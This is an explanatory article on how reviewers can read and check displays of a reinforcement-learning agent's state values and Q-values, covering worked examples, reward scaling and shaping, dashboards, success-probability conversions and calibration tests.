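# Auditing a reinforcement learning agent with displays of its state values and Q-values

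## State values, Q-values and what a reviewer does with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games and to control robots, both simulated and real. Many of these agents learn to predict their future reward as well as how to act. The prediction is a number that an engineer can put on a screen at any moment while the agent runs. A value display is any presentation of these numbers to a person, such as a figure in the corner of a video, a bar beside each possible action, a curve over time, or a heatmap over a floor plan.

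The reviewer looks at the display and has to judge whether the agent works properly and whether to trust it. State values and Q-values are easy to display, but reviewers can easily misread them, mostly because each has an exact meaning that the everyday word "value" does not convey.

### The loop and its quantities

At each step the agent receives a state, s, which describes its situation, and picks an action, a. The environment, meaning everything the agent acts on, returns a reward, r, and a new state, s′. For an agent that plays an Atari game, the state is the last few screen images, the action is a joystick movement and the reward is the change in score.

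OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field's key concepts, distinguishes a state, which describes the world completely, from an observation, which may leave things out. It notes that the usual notation uses "state" for both. This matters to a reviewer because an obstacle outside the camera's view cannot lower the agent's value estimate, even if the reviewer can see it.

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Depending on the policy, the agent either always takes the same action in a given state or chooses partly at random.

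The return is the sum of the rewards from time t on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value, so distant rewards have less effect on any number computed from the return. OpenAI's guide justifies discounting intuitively, because money now is better than money later, and mathematically, because an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not have a finite total. It also notes that practitioners often train for the undiscounted total but estimate values with a discount, so the value on the display may be discounted when the score in the results table is not.

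The state value is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all randomness in the environment and the policy, so a single value does not show how much the returns vary. For example, a state that leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.5 has the same V as one that leads to a fair coin flip between rewards of 0 and 1.

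The Q-value attaches the same forecast to one particular action. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a now, whether or not its policy would have, and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

Averaging the Q-values in a state, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks that action, gives back V(s). The advantage is the difference between the two:

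$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In words, it is how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average.

A critic is a network that estimates values during training while a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions. The critic's output, V_w(s), approximates the state value V(s), where w denotes the network's adjustable weights. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic. A reviewer who displays the critic's output therefore sees a forecast about the actor's behaviour that the actor did not use to choose its action. A Q-learning agent has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the display can show the values that determined its choice.

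### A corridor worked by hand

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of cells with a goal at one end. It receives a reward of 1 when it stands on the goal cell, and the episode ends there. No other cell gives a reward. The agent can move one cell forward or back at each step, and its policy is to always move forward. Gamma is 0.99.

A cell T steps from the goal has a value of V = γ^T, because the reward of 1 is multiplied by γ once for each step. With γ = 0.99, a cell ten steps from the goal has a value of 0.99^10, or about 0.904.

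Both Q-values at that cell follow from the values of its neighbours. A step forward gives no immediate reward and leads to the cell nine steps out, so Q(forward) = 0 + 0.99 × 0.99^9 = 0.904. A step back leads to the cell eleven steps out, from which the policy walks forward again, so Q(back) = 0 + 0.99 × 0.99^11 = 0.99^12, or about 0.886. Stepping back therefore delays the reward by two steps, which lowers the return by 0.018 at this discount, and repeating the mistake lowers it further. The advantage of going back is −0.018. The advantage of going forward is exactly zero, even though it is the best action available, because the advantage compares an action with what the policy already does, and this policy already goes forward.

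The agent is certain to reach the goal in this corridor, so the 0.904 is not a probability either. It is below 1 only because the reward is delayed. A reviewer who reads it as "90% sure of reaching the goal" misunderstands the agent, and nothing on the screen will correct the mistake.

What a value means depends on how the designer wrote the reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a problem called Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to climb it. The reward is −1 on every step until the car reaches the goal, with no discounting, so the learned value without its minus sign estimates the number of steps left. Using this reward in the corridor would change every number on the display but not the agent's behavior. The cell ten steps from the goal would have a state value of −10 and Q-values of −10 and −12.

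### How the agent comes by its estimates

Nobody gives the agent the formula 0.99^T. It starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects each one towards the reward it has just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The learning rate α scales each correction. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and the slightly better-informed one made a step later.

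Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at zero, α is 0.5 and the agent walks straight to the goal on each run. The first run changes only the goal cell, from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, the cell before it moves halfway towards 0.99 × 0.5, to about 0.25. Each later run reaches one cell further back, so the cell ten steps from the goal stays at zero until the eleventh run. Early in training, a zero on the display can therefore mean that no information has reached that state yet, rather than that the agent is likely to fail from there.

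*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied the same kind of correction to a neural network, the deep Q-network. The network takes in four processed screen images and outputs a Q-value for every available joystick action in a single pass, so a display can show every alternative without extra computation by the network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between each estimate and its target. The target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so errors can spread back to earlier states in the same way as information about rewards.

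Learning methods differ in which next estimate they use. Q-learning corrects Q(s,a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which assumes that the agent will take the highest-rated action next. SARSA corrects it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where a′ is the action the agent really does take next. (The name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.) With enough experience, Q-learning heads for the value of the best policy and SARSA for the value of the policy the agent is following, mistakes included.

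SARSA and Q-learning learn different values whenever the agent does not always take its top-rated action. During training it usually doesn't, because it has to try other actions. Mnih and colleagues had their agent pick a random action on every step at first and on one step in ten later on. If the agent in the corridor also acts randomly on one step in ten, half of those random actions go forward, so it steps the wrong way on 5% of its moves. If the corridor is long, the true value of this policy ten steps from the goal is about 0.894. SARSA would approach that figure, while Q-learning would still give 0.904, the value of always stepping forward.

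A difference of 0.01 is harmless. The difference would matter along the edge of a cliff, because Q-learning would rate the path at the edge by what a walker who never slips can earn there. The Atari agent took one action in twenty at random even in its evaluation runs, so its Q-values were those of a slightly better player than the one on the screen. A reviewer should find out which policy a displayed value belongs to before calling it wrong.

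### The reviewer's four questions

Reviewers inherited value displays from the researchers who built the agents. Mnih and colleagues plotted the predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game, beside three screenshots, and by 2015 the same team had added plots for Breakout and Pong. The plots illustrated that the network had learned something sensible. A reviewer needs more from them, and the need comes down to four questions: what the agent expects, which alternatives it rates close, whether its expectation came true, and whether it expects reward for the right reasons. ("Expects" is shorthand throughout for "has a learned estimate of".)

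The state value is the future reward the agent expects from its current state. For a Q-learning agent, the highest Q-value in the state gives the same information. In the Seaquest plot, the value jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and drops back to roughly its old level once the enemy is gone. It drops because V counts only future reward and the agent has already received the points for that enemy, though someone new to these curves may misread the drop as a sign of trouble.

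The height of the curve also needs careful interpretation. In training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so the curve shows a predicted, discounted count of rewarding events, regardless of how many points each was worth. They also tracked progress by averaging the highest Q-value over a fixed set of game states, and this average rose far more smoothly than the score. That makes it a convenient measure of training, but a rise shows only that the network predicts more reward, and the score is needed to tell whether the agent earns more.

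A reviewer needs the Q-values of all the actions side by side to see which ones the agent rates as close. Advantages also work, because they differ by the same amounts. The difference between the best and second-best values is the action gap. In Pong, a trained deep Q-network rated every action at about 0.7 while the ball was still travelling towards its paddle. Moments later "up" was still high, but "down" had fallen to −0.9 because moving down would now miss the ball and lose a point. The values were close at first because the choice hardly mattered at that distance, not because the agent was confused. A critic that estimates only V doesn't allow this comparison. The actor's probabilities don't either, since they show how often it would pick each action but not how much reward it would lose by picking a worse one.

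A reviewer can check whether the expectation came true by comparing V at some moment with the return that followed. If the corridor agent's display shows a V of 0.904 ten steps from the goal, but the agent takes twenty steps to arrive, the return from that moment is 0.99^20, or about 0.818, and the forecast was 0.086 too high. One miss proves little when chance affects the outcome, because even a correct forecast of 0.5 for a coin flip scored 0 or 1 is off by 0.5 every time.

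The temporal-difference error helps a reviewer find the step where the agent went wrong. With accurate values, the error is zero on every forward step in the corridor, even though V rises slightly as the agent nears the goal. On a step back from the tenth cell, the error is −0.018.

The question about right reasons is the hardest of the four and can't be answered with a single number. A reviewer can look at how V changes when a particular thing enters or leaves the scene and, where the designer has split the Q-value by type of reward, at the size of each part. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers while fighting off submarines and sharks, and has to refill the oxygen before it runs out. *Graying the black box* (2016), a study of what deep Q-networks learn, grouped the game's states into clusters and compared their value estimates. The estimates were no higher for states with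 a diver available or already on board, or for states close to refuelling. The agent sometimes treated a diver as an enemy and shot at it.

The comparison is loose, since states with divers in them may differ from the rest in other ways, and the network may not be the one behind the 2013 plot. Still, the two findings are worryingly consistent. An agent that earns its points by shooting can produce a plausible value curve whenever an enemy appears, and may even predict those points accurately, so it could do well on the first and third questions while missing much of the game. The deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues trained averaged 1,705 points at Seaquest, while their expert human player scored 28,010.

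## Choosing which number to show and in what form

Before choosing between a bar and a curve, the person building a display should find out which part of the system produced the number and whether the agent uses it to choose actions. If the agent doesn't use it, the display can look sensible even when it doesn't match what the agent does.

### Where the number comes from

A deep Q-network is easy to audit this way because it takes the action with the highest displayed Q-value, except when it occasionally moves at random. If errors in the Q-values change which action ranks highest, the behaviour will be wrong too, and a reviewer can see both the values and the behaviour on one screen.

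In an actor-critic agent, the critic guides training and the actor then runs without it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested how far the actor's behavior can differ from what the critic values. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

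They then examined the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. To find out whether the actor was also heading for the end wall, they built levels where the agent could pass through it. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just left of this wall, so an actor with the same target should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

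Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and that neither had learned the intended goal of getting the coin. It may be too strong to say that the critic had learned a goal, because a critic only forecasts reward. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the critic's outputs beyond the wall are extrapolations. Either way, a reviewer who used this critic's curve to predict the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall would have been wrong every time, and would have seen no sign of the problem on ordinary levels, where the wall stops the agent anyway.

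A critic can also describe a different policy from the one on the screen. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their critic is a separate network that estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and they use it to label training data. If a recorded action's advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". On the real task, the robot model receives the positive label and does not need the critic.

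That critic learns from all the data collected so far, which mixes human demonstrations, human corrections and runs by earlier versions of the robot, so it estimates how well that mixture would perform from the current state. Amin and colleagues report that their method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, so a critic trained on the older runs would probably underestimate the newest version of the robot.

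Agents that search ahead need a different display. A Go program of the AlphaZero type examines many continuations, combines the network's estimates of the positions they lead to, and picks its move from the results. The network's initial estimate for a move can be high even though the search has found a reply that refutes it. The reviewer should see the search's estimate for each move, ideally beside the network's initial one, to see where the search changed the choice.

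Some language models have no critic, so there is no value to display. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does away with the critic, typically a network as large as the language model itself. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for answers that a checker scores 1 or 0:

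$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. The advantage can't be computed until the model has finished writing, and it can't show where a wrong answer went wrong.

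Other language models have a critic. *VRPO* (2025) trains a language model with a value model and displays each token's advantage, showing which parts of an answer training reinforces. A reviewer who wants a value display for a language model should first ask how its developers trained it.

### What units the number is in

The reward clipping in Mnih and colleagues' Atari agent hides large differences in score. *Graying the black box* reports that in Seaquest, an enemy is worth 20 points at the start of the game and a rescued diver can be worth as much as 1,000 later. No display of that agent's values can show this difference, because the network never received the unclipped rewards.

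Rescaling is less destructive but just as easy to misread. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every value and every gap by ten but leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and colleagues scale their critic's output to lie between −1 and 0, using the length of each task's longest episode. If the longest episode lasts 200 seconds in one task and 600 in another, a value of −0.5 means 100 seconds of remaining work in the first and 300 in the second.

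The value is an average and a failed episode carries a large penalty, so −0.5 might also describe a robot that will either finish soon or fail. This critic's full output gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of return, so it can distinguish the two cases. When a critic outputs probabilities like this, the reviewer should be able to see the spread as well as the average.

Reward shaping causes a subtler change. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, and an arbitrary bonus can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding the following to the reward for each step from s to s′:

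$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Writing Q′ for the Q-value under the shaped reward, the effect on a display takes three lines to derive:

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+k+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+k})] = -\Phi(s_t)$$

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

$$Q'(s,a) - Q'(s,b) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

In the first line, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so only the starting state's potential remains (Φ must be zero where the episode ends). The second line takes the average over possible futures. In the third, Φ(s) drops out because it doesn't depend on the action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states the second line for the best possible policy, and *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) adds the matching result for state values, V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The potentials cancel along every path, so both results hold for any fixed policy.

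The corridor from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the designer sets the potential to −0.1 for every step that separates a cell from the goal. Ten steps from the goal, Φ is −1, so the two Q-values rise from 0.904 and 0.886 to 1.904 and 1.886, and the gap between them is still 0.018. Twenty steps from the goal, the state value rises from 0.818 to 2.818. The curve of V now falls all the way to the goal instead of climbing, although the agent behaves exactly as before. A reviewer who knows Φ can add it back to each value to restore the original curve.

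The same shift can appear without shaping. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares an agent that learns from shaped rewards with one that learns without shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), but the two agents choose actions with identical probabilities as long as those probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values. The height of a bar may therefore partly reflect the agent's initial Q-values.

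Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant c is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step therefore raises every value by 10 in a task that never ends. In a task that does end, the equivalence fails because the potential must be zero at the end. An agent in the corridor that received 0.1 per step could collect about 10 by wandering forever, but only about 1.95 by walking ten steps to the goal, so the best policy would change, and the gaps would change with it.

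### Bars, curves, heatmaps and dashboards

The choice of form depends on which of the four questions the reviewer is using the display to answer. In the table, we assume that the numbers are sound.

| Form | What does the agent expect? | Which alternatives are close? | Did the expectation come true? | Are the reasons right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value bars | Yes | Yes | Only beside the later return | No |
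| Advantages | No | Yes | No | No |
| Value curve over an episode | Yes | No | Yes, beside the rewards received | Partly, from what happens at each jump |
| Heatmap over states | Yes, for many states | No | No | Partly, by comparing states that differ in one respect |
| PolicyExplainer dashboard | Yes | Yes | By hand, from the recorded rewards | Partly |

Bars suit a Q-learning agent with a handful of actions, but starting them at zero makes small differences hard to see. In the corridor, the two bars differ in length by 2%, and by less than 1% under the shaped reward. Advantages remove the part of the Q-values that all actions in a state share, including any shaping potential. They therefore don't show how good the state itself is, and a state where every action leads to disaster can have the same advantages as one where every action leads to success.

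A critic that estimates only V can still supply advantages after the fact, for the actions that the agent took. Amin and colleagues calculate the advantage by adding the rewards over the next N steps to the critic's value at the end of those steps, then subtracting the value at the start. *PF-RL* (2026) tests a similar signal, called the progress advantage. Its researchers labelled pieces of real robot runs as progress, stagnation or regression, with ten pieces of each kind for each of four tasks. The median advantage was highest for progress and lowest for regression in every task, but some stretches of real progress scored near zero or below. The signal compares progress with a learned pace, so a slow success can look like a mistake. A display of advantages should mark zero as "about as expected".

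Papers on robot critics now commonly plot the critic's values over recorded episodes. Amin and colleagues do this for a successful folding task and an unsuccessful manipulation task, with falls in red, rises in green and matching camera frames above. They say that the critic correctly identifies mistakes and the speed of progress. Two episodes are too few to establish that in general, but the layout usefully lets a reviewer go straight from a red stretch to the frame where it began.

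The camera frames matter because a critic can respond to the picture more than to the robot's real position. *NavWAM* (2026), which presents a model that steers a robot towards a goal image, plots the value curve for a run towards a copier. The value started near the top of its range, dropped sharply when the copier left the camera's view as the robot followed a gentle bend, and partly recovered once the robot turned back towards the goal. The paper treats the drop as evidence that the value depends on the goal and not just on elapsed time. That seems right, but it also means a harmless turn can look like a serious setback. The paper warns that the curve should be read qualitatively and not as a calibrated probability of progress.

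Some curves that look like values measure something else. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) plot a "value" that measures progress, as defined by human annotations, from 0 at the start to 1 on completion. They divided 3,156 recorded robot episodes with parcels and medicine bottles into stages, gave each stage a fixed share of the total, and made the model's target value rise steadily through each stage. During a marked error the target falls, but never faster than it was rising before. The depth of a dip in the target therefore depends largely on how long the annotated error lasted, and a brief error with serious consequences would barely lower it. All the episodes end in success, so the model has no examples of a run that never recovers.

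Wang and colleagues solve a real problem with displaying averages. If a camera image could equally well show a task that is 20% or 80% complete, averaging the two gives 50%, which is certainly wrong. Their method instead shows the supported peak closest to the previous estimate. This makes the curve steadier, but it could stay on the wrong peak for a while, so a reviewer investigating a particular moment would benefit from asking for the whole distribution.

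Heatmaps cover places that no recorded episode visited. They work best when a state is little more than a position, because each map holds the rest of the state fixed while the position varies. In the Taxi problem, a standard exercise, a cab collects a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and drives to a destination. The value of a cell depends on the passenger's location and the destination. The passenger can be at one of four stops or in the cab, and the destination can be any of the four stops, so a complete picture needs 20 maps, and a single averaged map would not accurately describe any of those situations.

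An agent that learns from images has no floor plan on which to colour each state by its value. *Graying the black box* instead mapped Pacman states with t-SNE, which places states close together when the network represents them similarly, and coloured each point by its value. This helps find groups of states with surprisingly high values, but directions on the map have no meaning. Any heatmap may also include states that the agent rarely met in training, where the colours show little more than initial estimates.

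Dashboards put several of these forms side by side. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, groups visual interfaces with the methods that explain a policy as a whole, although some also let the user inspect a single decision. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, designed PolicyExplainer for people with no background in reinforcement learning. Two of its eight panels summarise the agent's actions and rewards, and a third maps the states, coloured by the chosen action. Another lists the states with their values, from "Very High" to "Very Low", in order of what the designers call criticality:

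$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

N_a is the number of actions, so criticality is how much better the best action is than a random one. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of states by criticality, but it can change the value labels beside it. The user can then open a state to see its features, follow the agent's path from there, and compare the Q-values of the actions, which are shown as a row of coloured swatches.

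In the last panel, users can click on the chosen action to ask why the agent took it, drag from there to another action to ask why the agent didn't take that one instead, or click on an action's icon to ask when the agent takes it. The answers come from a decision tree that Mishra and colleagues fitted to the policy, not from the Q-values. They deliberately overfitted the tree so that it agreed with the policy in at least 99% of states. The tree should be very accurate about when the agent takes an action, but it contains no information about expected reward.

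One of their own examples shows the limitation. A robot on a 4 × 4 grid can carry two boxes but only ever carries one. In a state where it passes a second box, the swatches show a slightly lower Q-value for picking the box up than for moving on. When the user queries this, the dashboard gives rules about the boxes' positions and the robot's remaining capacity. A further query shows that the robot picks up a box only when it isn't holding one, which generalizes what the user has already noticed. The robot earns 350 for each delivery and loses 1 per step, so a saved trip is worth only a few points. A small error in the learned Q-values could therefore have produced the behavior, and a copy of the policy can't reveal such an error.

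### Turning a Q-value into a chance of success

Most people can't interpret a Q-value of 0.621, so a designer may want to show a percentage instead. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes three ways to obtain one. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial in which non-experts rated explanations with percentages above those with raw Q-values. The main test in the 2020 paper uses a simulated robot that crosses a floor of six rooms to reach a table. The robot earns 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the floor, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

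The memory-based method counts. The program records every state and action in each training episode and computes

$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

where T_t is the number of times the robot has taken that action in that state, and T_s is the number of those times that belonged to a successful episode. After 50 episodes, the figures for the starting room were 48.09% for going left, 70.46% for going right and 64.24% for staying put. These are real frequencies, but they include the clumsy early episodes. A robot that failed on its first 50 attempts and succeeded on the next 50 would get 50%, even if it never failed again. The log also grows with every episode, which rules the method out for large problems.

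The learning-based method trains a second set of estimates alongside the Q-values:

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\,]$$

This is the SARSA update without a discount and with the reward replaced by a flag φ, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Once P has been learned, an action that is certain to lead to success has a P-value of 1, however many steps away the success is. The designer can also clip or shape the reward without changing what P means. The method requires a second table, or a second network for a task with images.

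P still depends on the policy. In the version of the task where every move works as intended, the learned probabilities settled near 90%, so the remaining 10% must come mostly from the robot's random choices during training. To describe the trained robot, an auditor should rerun the same update with exploration switched off.

The introspection-based method needs no extra memory because it computes the percentage from the Q-value. It assumes a single reward R at the end of the task, so that Q ≈ Rγⁿ for a robot that is n steps away. Solving for n gives

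$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q(s,a)}{R}$$

Up to here the reasoning is fine, as long as success is certain. Cruz and colleagues then divide n by 2·log_γ(10) and add 1. The discount factor cancels out, which leaves

$$\hat{P}_s \approx (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The number σ is the amount of randomness in the robot's moves, and it is zero when every move works as intended. With Q = 0.621 and R = 1 the formula gives 89.7%, exactly the figure that participants in the user trial saw.

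However, the derivation does not turn a distance into a probability. Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm and its constants to make the results resemble those of the other two methods. The table shows what goes wrong in simple cases with a known answer, where γ is 0.9, R is 1, σ is 0 and failure scores 0.

| Situation | True chance | Q-value | Displayed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success on this move | 100% | 1 | 100% |
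| Certain success ten steps away | 100% | 0.349 | 77% |
| Certain success 44 steps away | 100% | 0.010 | 0% |
| Coin flip on this move | 50% | 0.5 | 85% |
| One chance in ten on this move | 10% | 0.1 | 50% |

The formula treats delay as if it were risk. At this discount, each additional step from the goal lowers the displayed percentage by 2.3 points, and a different γ would change the percentage for a robot that behaves identically. Real risk has little effect. A robot with a 50% chance of succeeding on its next step is shown with a higher percentage than one that is certain to succeed in ten steps. But if failure gives a reward of −1, as it does in the six rooms, the same 50% chance has a Q-value of 0 and is displayed as 0%.

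Intermediate rewards make the displayed percentage even more misleading. In a second task, a robot arm earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects it sorts correctly, 1 for the sixth, and −1 for a mistake, which ends the episode. If each object takes three moves, a perfect run takes 18 moves and collects a total reward of 3, the R in the formula. An arm that always sorts every object correctly has a starting Q-value of 1.12, shown as 79%. An arm that always gets the last object wrong, and so never completes the task, has a starting Q-value of 0.78, shown as 71%.

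The published comparison looks much better than this. In the six rooms, the introspection-based figures had mean squared errors of 0.0065 to 0.0095 against the memory-based ones, or a typical difference of 8 to 10 percentage points. The learning-based figures had larger errors, from 0.0110 to 0.0178. But the table is only a few rooms from the start, so delay can't distort the figures much. The memory-based benchmark also includes failures from early training, so figures that differ from it aren't necessarily wrong.

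The published percentages need checking too. Cruz and colleagues give 95.8% for a Q-value of 0.744, but the formula gives 93.6%. In their later trial, one explanation pairs a Q-value of −0.411 with a 65.6% chance of success. A negative number has no logarithm, so the formula can't have produced that figure. It probably came from the memory-based method, which the trial also used.

The learning-based method is the best of the three for an audit, provided that the reviewer also sees the Q-values. The agent maximises discounted return rather than the probability of success, P. If it must choose between a move with a 90% chance of immediate success and a route that is certain to succeed on its fifth move, an agent with γ = 0.9 values the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.656, so it takes the riskier move. This would look like a malfunction to a reviewer who saw only P, but it follows from the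 agent's discount factor.

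## Checking whether the displayed values are accurate

The first section compared a single forecast in the corridor with the reward the agent then received. When chance affects the outcome, one comparison shows very little, so a proper check repeats the comparison over hundreds of states.

### Predicted against achieved

The test goes as follows:

1. Run the agent on episodes that it did not train on, with the settings it will have in use, including any random exploration.
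2. Pick one moment at random in each episode and save the value on the display.
3. Let the policy continue to the end of the episode, then compute the discounted return from the saved moment on, using the γ from training.
4. Put both numbers in the same units. If the developers clipped, rescaled or shaped the rewards in training, do the same to the rewards in the test. If the critic's output is normalised, convert it back.
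5. Sort the moments into bins by predicted value, and plot each bin's average prediction against its average return. An accurate critic's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance.

One moment per episode is enough because moments from the same episode share an ending. A hundred moments from one failed run therefore provide far less evidence than a hundred from separate runs. If an episode has no natural end, the reviewer can stop once discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. At γ = 0.99, a reward more than 460 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its full value.

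Cases have to be binned by their predicted value. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a predictor as calibrated if, among cases with the same predicted value, the outcomes match that value on average. If cases were binned by achieved return, even a perfect critic would look wrong, because its predictions would seem too low in lucky episodes and too high in unlucky ones.

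The numbers in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 episodes in which a robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing its task and 0 for failing, with no discounting.

| Predicted value | Episodes | Average prediction | Average return | Prediction minus return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 120 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 180 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
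| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The displayed values are reliable in the top bin and too high in the middle bin. Chance would typically move the average return by about 0.02 in the top bin, so the error there isn't meaningful. In the middle bin, chance would typically move it by about 0.03, and the error is five times that. A reviewer who sees 0.5 on this display should read it as about one in three. The expected calibration error, which weights each bin's error by its number of episodes, is about 0.10.

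The robot succeeds in about 45% of episodes, so a display that showed 0.45 in every state would do better on this test, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish likely successes from likely failures. The reviewer therefore needs a second measure, usually the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

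The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked a language model's critic during training and found that its AUC rose between steps 200 and 300. Over the same steps, the share of real successes among the attempts it scored above a fixed threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.54. The best-fitting threshold had moved from 0.46 to 1.08, so anyone used to the old scores would have misread the new ones. A calibration plot applies to only one saved version of the critic, so the reviewer has to redo it after every update.

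It is also important to test the displayed values on episodes that weren't used in training. *Mulligan* (2026) describes critics for real robots that insert markers and thread nuts. For one of the marker critics, 25,000 further updates raised the AUC on its training data to 1.000 but lowered it on two sets of recordings kept out of training, from 0.943 to 0.897 and from 0.910 to 0.862.

How developers train the critic also affects its calibration. *Start Classifying* (2026) compared two critics for language models that solve competition mathematics. The usual kind outputs one number and is trained with squared error. The other is trained as a classifier, assigns probabilities to many possible values, and reports their average. To estimate the chance of success from a partial answer, the researchers had the model complete it 256 times. The classifier's expected calibration error was 18.4%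 lower. Its advantage was largest on partial answers that were more likely to fail than succeed, which are probably the ones a reviewer most wants flagged. The usual critic was badly overconfident on those answers.

The same paper's figures suggest that the classifier, though better calibrated, separates right answers from wrong ones less than the usual critic does. With no discounting and a reward of 1 or 0, the advantage in this set-up is the outcome minus the predicted value. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US competition, the usual critic's average advantage was −0.597 for wrong answers and +0.227 for right ones, so its average predictions must have been 0.597 and 0.773, a gap of 0.18. The classifier's advantages were about −0.46 and +0.46, which means predictions of roughly 0.46 and 0.54, a gap of 0.08. This comparison assumes that the two sets of answers are comparable.

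For tasks too long to run to the end, *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the achieved return with the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This can make an error shared by all states look small. If every displayed value is 0.2 too high and γ is 0.99, the check shows an error of only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 on each step before the last. The full 0.2 appears on the last step of an episode, where there is no next value to offset it.

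### Why training statistics don't settle it

Low training error is not an adequate substitute for the test, because a critic can fit its training target closely and still predict the agent's returns poorly. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents to control simulated robots and measured each critic's error on fresh data, against both the target it had learned from and the returns the agent actually collected. For a two-legged walker, the error was small against the target but about 50% against the returns.

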